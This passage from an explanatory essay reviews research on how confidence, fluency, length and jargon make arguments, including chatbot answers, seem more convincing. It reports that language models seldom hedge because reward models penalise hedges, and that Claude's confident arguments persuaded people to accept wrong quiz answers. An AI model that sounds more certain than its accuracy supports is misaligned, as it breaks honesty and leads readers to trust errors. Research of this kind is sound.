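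Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first compared language models' tone with their accuracy in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded with strong confidence. For two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 39% and 49%. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or doubtful, so a reader could infer almost nothing about their accuracy from their tone.

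The researchers then gave bilingual speakers a version of the capital-cities task, leaving out Mandarin because the models seldom hedged in it. Participants relied on confident wording 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the models' error rates to estimate how often a reader would accept a confident wrong answer. The estimate for GPT-4o was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that readers rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That holds when they see only the opening words, but a reader who sees the whole answer might notice a problem.

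The Japanese results also show that the effect of a hedge depends on what readers are used to. The models hedged most in Japanese, but the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. If chatbots hedged everything, English readers might also stop paying attention to the hedges.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' whole answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. When the explanations were the models' ordinary ones, people overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had picked questions across the full range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, which may have made overestimates more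 likely.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Participants scored 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. If ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread, then

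AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a share. On that assumption, the participants' sensitivity (d′) was between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of the models' internal probabilities was between 0.9 and 1.1. The models' prose failed to pass on much of the available information about which answers to doubt.

A second experiment varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and the length from a bare answer to a long explanation. Surer wording and longer explanations both raised participants' confidence, but longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none). This pattern suggests that longer explanations made participants more willing to believe an answer, whether or not it was correct.

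Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an AI whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where a participant had happened to see doubtful wording on a low-confidence answer or sure wording on a high-confidence one. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to find the right answer even when they knew to doubt the model.

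### Hedges that make readers check

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which hedges improved people's accuracy even though they were placed on answers at random. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. One group saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half of the answers. These hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who worked without the AI were slightly more accurate than any of these groups, at 74.2%.

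A random hedge contains no information about which answers are wrong. It seems to have helped by making participants check elsewhere. Participants who saw first-person hedges searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and checking is most useful when the AI is wrong. In that group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% where the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% where the AI was right. These last comparisons are exploratory. Searching also helps only with questions it can settle, such as whether a treatment works. It can't settle whether a company may read its employees' messages.

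The weaker effect of impersonal hedges fits a distinction that Lohre (2020) tested. People who admitted doubt about their own knowledge seemed much less competent than people who attributed the doubt to the situation (d = 0.97). "I'm not sure" expresses the first kind of doubt, and "it's unclear" expresses the second. Kim and colleagues saw signs of the same distinction in participants' comments. Those who read first-person hedges more often mentioned the limits of the AI, and those who read impersonal ones more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question.

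### Why models seldom hedged

Zhou and colleagues traced the models' reluctance to hedge to a common stage of training. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. One openly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strongly confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

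Raters whose judgments were used in this stage of training tended to reject hedged answers, but they did not favor strongly confident ones. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strongly confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. These differences are small, but training can amplify a small, consistent preference. GPT and Llama models hedged more than they expressed certainty before this stage, and expressed certainty more than they hedged after it.

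Later studies suggest that hedging doesn't always make a writer less credible. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which people trusted an AI more when it expressed moderate uncertainty. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, provided they varied it more from one prediction to the next. This variation gives the impression that the adviser can tell easy questions from hard ones. A chatbot that hedged some answers at random would give the same impression without having that ability, and its hedges would only improve how it sounded.

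### Extra confidence for a machine

Readers may also see more confidence in an AI than in a person before reading anything by either. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person or a robot pick which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each choice seemed. The same program generated both agents' accuracy and response times, but participants gave the robot an average of 54.2 and the person 45.7. The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm". In another of the seven experiments, participants changed their own choices more often after advice from an algorithm than after equally accurate advice from a person.

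The cause seems to be people's existing beliefs about machines. In a test of this, participants saw one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The two then became equally accurate, but participants still saw more confidence in the one that had started out better (58.9 versus 55.1).

The gap shrank for general knowledge, where participants judged which of two countries had more people (63.2 for the algorithm and 59.1 for the person). It disappeared overall when the agents judged which emotion a face showed, although the order in which participants saw the agents made a difference. This suggests that an AI may have no such advantage on moral questions if people doubt that machines are good at them. But the faces showed posed emotions, so each judgment still had a right answer. The agents also gave no reasons, whereas a fluent moral argument might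 itself persuade readers that the machine is competent.

### Models against paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of AI and human persuasion on questions with known answers. In its first study, some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers, while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either a person, paid for success, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. The quiz takers knew only that the advice might or might not be helpful.

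Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer that human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. Treating each argued-for answer as advice to accept or reject gives approximate values for sensitivity and acceptance bias:

| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
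| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

These values come from group averages, and individuals differed widely. They suggest that Claude mainly made people more willing to accept whatever it argued for, and only slightly worse at telling right from wrong. This is roughly what the confidence view predicts.

Claude's messages averaged 70 words at about an eighth-grade reading level, while the human messages averaged 14 words at below a fourth-grade level. The more persuasive messages were therefore harder to read, which fits poorly with the fluency view. Liu and colleagues suggest that such complexity may signal expertise, and they use the confidence heuristic to explain the effect of Claude's tone. But longer messages also have more room for reasons, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of style and content.

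The paper's evidence about tone comes from an exploratory analysis of word counts. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", than people did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them more. Multiplying the difference in use (0.15) by the estimated effect on compliance (10.40) gives an estimate that these words account for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly eight-point advantage. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging did not predict compliance. Nobody assigned the words at random, so maximizers may accompany something else that persuades. A second study gives another reason for caution, because DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study.

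Claude's advantage also faded. Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point per question, while they stayed level. The decline came mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers' compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite its arguments against it. Like the participants who learned of the witness's mistake, they seem to have trusted a confident speaker less after catching an error. Or they may have grown tired of Claude's rhetoric, which was more repetitive than people's.

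Such learning may be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues ran a longer game, with feedback after each answer, in which an AI made five confident errors in the first 20 rounds. Over the next 30 rounds its tone always indicated whether it was right, but participants made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 97% for a group whose AI's tone had been reliable from the start.

### Conviction and knowledge in moral arguments

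Quiz takers could catch Claude's mistakes because they knew some of the answers. A reader of moral advice has no answer key to show how often the adviser was right, and so has no known values to put into the formula for P(right | sure). The reader can still catch a chatbot in a factual error, a contradiction or a missing step, and any of these might damage its credibility as the witness's mistake did. But to spot a missing step, the reader has to check the reasoning, which a confident tone is supposed to make unnecessary.

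A confident tone may also mean something different in a moral argument. A friend who says that reading the messages would be "clearly wrong" may mean that they have thought the question through, or may be expressing how strongly they feel and how firmly they hold the view. That conviction is useful to know about, since the listener may share the friend's values or need their help, but it is not evidence that the argument is sound. Mistaking an expression of conviction for a claim to knowledge is an error that doesn't arise in a quiz about capital cities.

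None of these studies varied hedging in moral advice. An experiment that did would have to consider where in the argument the hedge appears, which hardly matters when the answer is just the name of a city. In the laptop argument, changing "that consent plainly extends to the reading of their private messages" to "may extend" puts the doubt at the missing step, where it could prompt a reader to ask for a reason. Adding "this is a difficult question, and people disagree" before the verdict attributes the doubt to the question instead. Based on Lohre's results, this should reduce the writer's credibility only a little, but the claim about consent would still contain the word "plainly".

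## The view that irrelevant detail makes a weak explanation look better

The note on Latin in the polished laptop argument has no obvious role in the fluency and confidence views. But it makes the writer seem learned, and a reader may conclude that the argument is better supported than it is. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in science, where irrelevant technical material makes an explanation seem better than it is. They call this the seductive allure effect.

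### Two effects with similar names

The similarly named seductive details effect concerns how much people learn. Teachers often add jokes, cat videos or background music to hold a class's attention. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students, in which students who learned with such extras did worse on tests. A newer meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, presented in April 2026, covers 177 effects from 50 studies, with an average of g = −0.16. If scores follow bell curves, a random student who had the extras would outscore a random student who did not about 45% of the time. The harm was greatest for comprehension. According to QIC-WD's *Seductive Details in Training*, a summary for course designers, the harm is also worse for learners who know nothing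 about the subject, and it does not depend on how close the detail is to the main content.

Both effects can occur in the same reader, who then takes in less of an argument and thinks more highly of it. A vivid story about one employee's messages might distract a reader from the step from policy to consent, even if it doesn't make the argument seem better. The allure effect threatens judgment more directly, because it affects how good the reasons seem.

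### Good and bad explanations, with and without the brain

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues demonstrated the allure effect in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008). They wrote good and bad explanations for 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know.

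Each explanation also had a version that mentioned the brain. For the curse of knowledge, the added detail was that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge. This locates the error in the brain but does not explain why it happens. The good and bad explanations included the same detail.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the results for 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying when it was added. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure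 of neuroscience explanations*, point out that the neuroscience students were more attracted to the irrelevant material than the novices were.

### Why it matters which explanations gain more

The allure view predicts that irrelevant detail lowers sensitivity (d′) by helping bad explanations more than good ones. The difference between their average ratings changes as follows:

gap with detail = gap without detail + (boost for good − boost for bad)

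If irrelevant detail raises the ratings of good and bad explanations equally, the gap between them stays the same, as it would if people had lowered their threshold for acceptance. If bad explanations gain more, the gap shrinks, and people become less able to tell good explanations from bad ones unless the ratings also become less spread out. When that ability falls, the detail has hidden part of what was wrong with the bad explanations.

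In an experiment from the 2015 paper, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to choose the more satisfying of two explanations, one good and one bad, or to call them equal. Participants chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned neuroscience, and 51.7% of the time when only the bad one did. Neuroscience may have hidden the flaw, but a fixed bonus for any mention of the brain would produce the same drop. Pairs in which both explanations mentioned neuroscience provide a better test. If neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, people should have chosen the good one less often in these pairs than when neither mentioned it. They chose it more often, 72.0% of the time. Perhaps seeing the same detail twice made it easy to ignore, but the result does not support the idea that the detail hid the flaw.

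### Length

In the 2008 materials, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer. People tend to prefer longer explanations, according to the review of earlier work in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018). People also like explanations that cite more causes, or that merely attach an empty label to what they are meant to explain.

In another of the 2015 experiments, Weisberg and colleagues separated length from content by writing short and long versions of explanations, with and without neuroscience. They padded the long versions without neuroscience with superfluous remarks about psychology. On a scale from −3 to +3, long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently and by about the same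 amount, so the effect of neuroscience isn't only due to the added words. The best-fitting statistical model had no term for a larger neuroscience boost in bad explanations, so the effect in this experiment looks more like a general rise in ratings.

Later researchers did not always control for length. The Psychologist criticised a study of articles about education in which the versions with neuroscience were also longer and had more pictures. The same problem would affect any comparison between the short and the polished laptop arguments.

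### Reference to a more basic science

The neuroscience effect did not depend on technical vocabulary. In the last of the 2015 experiments, plain references to "brain scans" had as much effect as references to fMRI and the parietal lobe. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, proposed that people favour reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Adding neuroscience to a psychological explanation would then appeal to people for the same reason as adding chemistry to a biological one.

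They tested this on 259 people with findings from six fields, keeping the versions of each explanation within four words of each other in length. One item asked why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that the males are defending territory, and the bad one was little more than a statement that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions added that aggression is associated with testosterone and other hormones. Across all fields, reductive explanations had an average rating of 1.26 and the others 1.04, but the preference reversed in social science, where references to individual psychology lowered ratings.

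Reductive detail narrowed the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations among online workers but not among undergraduates. Such narrowing suggests that the detail hides flaws. Among the online workers, it raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and of good ones from 1.71 to 1.80, so the gap fell from 1.19 to 0.81. Dividing the gap by the typical spread of ratings in the study, about 1.7 points, gives a rough counterpart of d′ that falls from 0.70 to 0.48. Part of this drop could come from the scale, since good explanations had less room to rise.

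Several later experiments have failed to find the reductive preference. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find it in three preregistered experiments, some with materials identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect is weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility*, a conference abstract on three such experiments, also reported no difference between politicised and apolitical topics. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records another failed replication, by Boyce and colleagues (2023). This result is less informative because participants did not reliably rate good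 explanations above bad ones either, which suggests that the experiment was poor at detecting differences of any kind.

### Pictures, satisfaction and belief

The most famous version of the claim comes from McCabe and Castel (2008), who found that people agreed more with a news article when it came with an image of a brain. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study ten times with 1,971 people in total, using an article which concluded that brain scans can detect lies. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study.

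Michael and colleagues also repeated the 2008 test of neuroscience text in bad explanations five times. Across these replications, the text raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.57), whereas the effect of pictures had been close to zero. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) likewise found that pictures added nothing to neuroscience text. Neither text result shows that neuroscience hides flaws, because the replications tested only bad explanations, and in the 2015 experiment the text improved ratings of good explanations as well as bad ones.

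A 2023 meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite as support, found an average effect of g = 0.25 for people without relevant expertise. The average fell to 0.20 without eight outlying results, and small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature. Adding neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and felt understanding by 0.28, but ratings of agreement and convincingness by only 0.09. More than half of the results on convincingness came from studies of brain images, the weakest version of the effect, but the remaining results were also close to zero.

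This difference matters for moral arguments because a reader may enjoy an answer that mentions Kant, and feel better informed by it, without becoming more willing to accept its verdict. Irrelevant detail could therefore have a marked effect in an experiment where participants only rate how good the argument is, and almost none in one where they judge whether the company may read the messages.

### Who is swayed, and by how much

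Väth and colleagues ran an online study with 430 people, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. They added the irrelevant neuroscience as a separate sentence, leaving the explanation itself unchanged. The addition raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, as in 2008. But they found no significant evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, so they did not replicate the part of the original finding that would imply that irrelevant detail hides flaws.

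In their classroom data, by contrast, irrelevant neuroscience mainly made a good explanation look worse. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience barely changed the rating of the bad explanation (from −0.04 to 0.07) but lowered the rating of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28, so the gap between them shrank from 0.87 to 0.21. Irrelevant detail can therefore make sound and flawed reasoning harder to tell apart without making people more likely to accept the flawed reasoning. But the students rated explanations of only one phenomenon, the researchers fitted no statistical model to the ratings, and the results varied so much from year to year that it took about 400 students to get a stable pattern.

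### Jargon as a stand-in for the missing reason

The strongest evidence that detail can hide a flaw comes from *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), which reports nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. One item concerned why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light is electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy absorbs and gives off again as light.

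Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5. It had no effect on complete explanations, which scored 4.4 in plain words. In a second test that included both kinds, jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 and did not reliably change it for complete ones. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Participants did see fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted statistically for much of the gain in satisfaction. This support is limited, because people may report fewer gaps in an explanation simply because they like it. But the effect also appeared with invented words such as "dryholysis", which gave readers no information.

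The other views of polish don't easily explain these results. Readers found circular explanations more satisfying with jargon, even though it never made explanations easier to understand and made them harder when it replaced plain words. The fluency view predicts the opposite. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, as the confidence heuristic might predict for any sign of knowledge, but it did this for complete explanations too, without raising their ratings.

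The contrast with Väth and colleagues may depend on where the irrelevant detail appears. The leptons are presented as a cause in the explanation, whereas a separate sentence about the frontal lobe is easier to recognise as an extra. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues similarly noticed that neuroscience had a weaker effect in an item that mentioned it only in the first sentence. They suggested that this made its irrelevance easier to see.

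Cruz and Lombrozo do not think that readers who respond to jargon are necessarily irrational. A term can stand in for knowledge that experts have and remind readers to defer to them. Language models may weaken this link between jargon and expertise. Cruz and Lombrozo warn that a model that learns what people like in explanations could come to use jargon by default. They did not test explanations written by AI, but their worry is consistent with the earlier finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer AI explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot wrong answers.

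### Detail that does no work in a moral argument

None of these experiments used moral arguments. Studies of mock juries come closer, but they rarely isolate irrelevant detail. Michael and colleagues describe one by McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in which written evidence from a brain scan meant to detect lies led to more guilty verdicts, but had less influence when its validity was questioned. Such a scan would be relevant to guilt if it worked, so those jurors may simply have trusted a poor method. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that neuroscience has only a modest impact on whether people attribute free will to someone with an addiction. Here too, facts about the brain may be a legitimate reason to change one's mind about how much control a person has.

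Impressive details in a moral argument can be relevant to the topic without supporting the step that needs support. Suppose the chatbot adds that, for Kant, respect for persons requires their consent. This helps to explain why consent matters, but the laptop argument fails at the claim that staff consented. An invented statistic that 80% of large companies monitor work devices would, even if true, show only that monitoring is common. It would begin to support that claim if the chatbot argued that staff knew monitoring was common and so understood what they were accepting. The chatbot might also mention that the policy is 14 pages long and that the legal department revised it in the spring. These details suggest care, but the policy could still leave out private messages.

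If Cruz and Lombrozo are right about how jargon works, the Latin note is one of the less dangerous additions, because it comes in brackets after the doubtful claim and isn't presented as a link in the argument. A learned phrase would mislead more effectively if it replaced the missing step: "In accepting the policy they gave derivative consent, which extends to the reading of their private messages." The phrase "derivative consent" is made up for this example, much like "dryholysis". A reader who assumes that philosophers have defined it may also assume that their definition connects the policy with the messages.

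Relevance is harder to judge in ethics than in these experiments, where specialists could confirm that the added science explained nothing. Someone who judges acts by their consequences will care about facts that someone who judges acts by whether they violate rights will set aside. But a critic can often show that an argument doesn't use a fact it mentions, without deciding whether a better argument could use it.

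### A deletion test

Readers can check for idle detail by deleting it and asking whether any step of the argument has lost its support. Applied to the polished laptop answer, the test gives these results:

| Words removed | What the argument loses |
|---|---|
| "The question is simpler than it first appears" | Nothing |
| "plainly" and "clearly" | Nothing |
| The note on Latin | Nothing |
| The remarks about uneasy employees | Nothing |
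| "Every member of staff accepted the company's laptop policy" | The fact on which the claim of consent rests |
| The claim that consent extends to private messages | The only link between the policy and the verdict |

Deleting the irrelevant detail leaves something close to the three-sentence version. The reader still has to find the gap by asking what supports each remaining step, but the detail no longer hides it.

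Deleting a technical term from a step in an argument may leave a broken sentence, so the reader can restate the term in plain words instead. For example, "derivative consent" becomes something like "consent to one thing that counts as consent to another", which shows that the argument still has to explain why it counts. If the reader cannot say what the term means, the chatbot can supply a definition, which then has to provide the missing reason.

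Cruz and Lombrozo found that a similar exercise works for scientific explanations. After participants tried to explain a phenomenon themselves, their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if the explanations contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if they did not. Trying to answer a follow-up question also reduced the advantage of jargon. Like the deletion test, both tasks make readers look for the content behind the words, though neither involves deleting anything.

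The test can mislead when an argument gives more than one sufficient reason for its conclusion. If the policy mentioned private messages and staff had also agreed to monitoring in a separate letter, either reason could be deleted and the conclusion would still stand, yet both are relevant. Deleting such details together as well as one at a time solves this problem. The test also cannot reveal a false premise, since the conclusion may depend on it, or people the argument leaves out, such as the friends and relatives who wrote to the employees.

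## Two rival views: readers weigh the reasons, or they take only the verdict

On the fluency, confidence and allure views, the way an argument is presented changes how good it seems. Two other positions in psychology give presentation a much smaller role, for opposite reasons. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people are good at judging the arguments others give them, so polish should seldom make a bad one convincing. Jonathan Haidt thinks that moral judgments rarely rest on arguments at all. If Haidt is right, neither the quality of the reasons nor the quality of the prose matters much.

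### Why listeners should be hard to fool

People depend on others for much of what they know, and others may be mistaken or lying. Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), argue that humans therefore have epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Sperber, in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), adds that this vigilance does much to keep speakers honest, because they gain less from lying when listeners are likely to notice.

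Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning builds on this idea. They propose that reasoning works best when people exchange arguments in dialogue. A speaker can save effort by opening with a weak argument, because the listener will object if it fails to convince and the speaker can then improve it. A listener who accepted weak arguments would end up with false beliefs. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy when they produce arguments and strict when they judge other people's, a combination that Mercier and three co-authors call selective laziness.

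Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how good they find it for a given amount of effort. For example, a mathematical proof convinces a competent audience even when a scoundrel presents it. Mercier and Sperber report that when Trouche, Shao and Mercier attributed equally strong arguments to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

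Polish might likewise affect how much effort readers make more than how well they judge, and it could even help them judge. The polished laptop argument puts accepting the policy in step 1 and consenting to the reading of messages in step 2, so anyone who looks for the gap between the two will find it more easily than in a rambling paragraph.

### Rejecting one's own argument

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) compared how people treat the same argument when they make it themselves and when someone else presents it to them. The study gave 237 people in the United States five logic puzzles, each with an unstated premise. Participants picked one of five answers to each puzzle and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the puzzles again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside an answer and argument attributed to "another participant", and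 could change their minds.

On one puzzle, the reminder falsely attributed a different answer to the participant, and the answer and argument presented as a stranger's were the participant's own. Of the 47% who did not report noticing the switch, 56% rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones.

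In a second experiment, 174 people gave quick, intuitive answers and then wrote arguments for them. Participants who later mistook their own arguments for a stranger's had kept 76% of their right answers and 80% of their wrong ones while writing, so writing the arguments did not help them find their errors. When they judged the same arguments as a stranger's, they accepted 57% of those for right answers and 31% of those for wrong ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about zero to 0.68, and acceptance bias (c) rose from −0.77 to 0.17. The comparison is rough, because keeping an answer differs from accepting an argument, but it suggests that people became both stricter and more discerning.

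The analysis left out everyone who reported noticing the switch, who were more likely to have solved the puzzle. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a report on the study in Discover magazine, mentions the sceptical reading that some of those who missed it were not paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they missed the switch, but not why they rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones. A more serious difficulty is that participants had two answers in front of them, one of which was correct, and may have recognised the better answer without weighing the argument.

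Other research also suggests that strong arguments persuade more than weak ones. Trouche and colleagues cite Petty and Wegener's (1998) review of studies on attitude change, and experiments in which people accepted the right answer to a reasoning problem after reading or hearing an argument for it. *Arguments, more than confidence, explain the good performance of reasoning groups* (2014) reports one of these experiments, which used the Cognitive Reflection Test. The conclusion in the paper's title counts against the confidence view.

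All these problems had correct answers, but Mercier extends the claim to ethics. He argues that people reason better in groups, where they hear one another's arguments, and that groups can converge on better moral judgments. *The power of moral arguments* (Mercier, Castelain and colleagues, 2017) found that arguments can change people's minds even on some emotionally charged moral questions. But a clever fallacy might also change minds, so supporting the view also requires evidence that sound moral arguments change more minds than flawed ones.

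Readers also examine an argument less thoroughly when they agree with its conclusion, according to Trouche and colleagues, and the experiments on believable conclusions suggest the same. The manager who asked the chatbot hopes to read the messages and is therefore likely to go easy on the laptop argument, while an employee who reads the same text has a motive to look for the missing step.

### The case for trusting ease

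A defender of readers can also argue that it is reasonable to take ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, borrow a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that reliably produces true beliefs. They require the process to do better than chance. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an easily processed, or fluent, statement is true:

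P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true | fluent) = P(true). If most statements people have encountered are true, most of the fluent ones are too.

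In their example, 90 of 100 fluent statements are true, and people judge 60% of the statements to be true. That is about the rate Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) observed for repeated trivia. People would then be right about 54 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones, or 58% overall, which is better than guessing.

Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most familiar statements are true. The Great Pyramid has one height, but people can get it wrong in countless ways, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular error. Speakers usually try to say what they believe. True statements also fit together, and people process coherent material more easily even when they don't notice the coherence. This last reason applies most directly to arguments, since the steps of a good argument also fit together.

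But if true and false statements become equally easy to process, ease does not help anyone tell them apart. The justification then rests entirely on the assumption that most statements are true. In the example, someone who ignored ease and believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper showed that the chance of a fluent statement being true depends heavily on which statements one counts. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true ones and one in 1,000 of the false ones are fluent. A fluent statement then has only a 25% chance of being true, even though fluency is a strong clue to truth in this example. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people have to judge the statements they actually encounter.

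They concede that advertising and political campaigns are exceptions, since these may repeat false claims. They also find it harder to justify trusting ease of processing for beliefs that have no clear outside standard. Their example is the belief that monarchy is a good form of government, which people living under one may find easier to process. Many moral claims are similar. An argument that appeals to opinions common in the reader's society will be easy to follow, but that ease may show only that the opinions are common.

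*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, by Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, makes a stronger case for repetition by treating each statement as evidence from a source that sometimes errs. In a simplified example with invented figures, a question has one right answer and four wrong ones, all equally likely beforehand. A source gives the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. An answer it gives once has an 80% chance of being right. If the source answers again independently and gives the same answer, the chance rises to 98%, because random errors seldom coincide. If the source is right only 10% of the time, the chance is 10% after one statement and about 5% after two, so repetition should reduce belief.

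The example also shows that a reader gains no new evidence when a chatbot restates its earlier answer within a conversation, because the chatbot has not worked through the question again.

In the experiment for *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, participants first saw 16 news headlines, of which either 12 or 4 were true. They later rated how much they believed a mix of old and new headlines. Repetition increased belief much less when most of the first headlines had been false. For most participants in that condition, repetition did not increase belief, and some believed headlines less if they had seen them before. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* similarly proposes that people's general tendency to believe what they read is an adaptation to surroundings where most information is accurate.

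Readers may adjust less well when the only warning is the kind of source. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found the truth effect in contexts with little advertising and in contexts with a lot, although advertisers have an obvious motive to mislead. The effect was absent when people focused on accuracy as they read.

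### When every argument is polished

Polish is a more useful clue if sound arguments are polished more often than flawed ones. This is plausible for human writers, since people who have thought a problem through can often explain it more clearly. The calculation is the same as for a confident tone.

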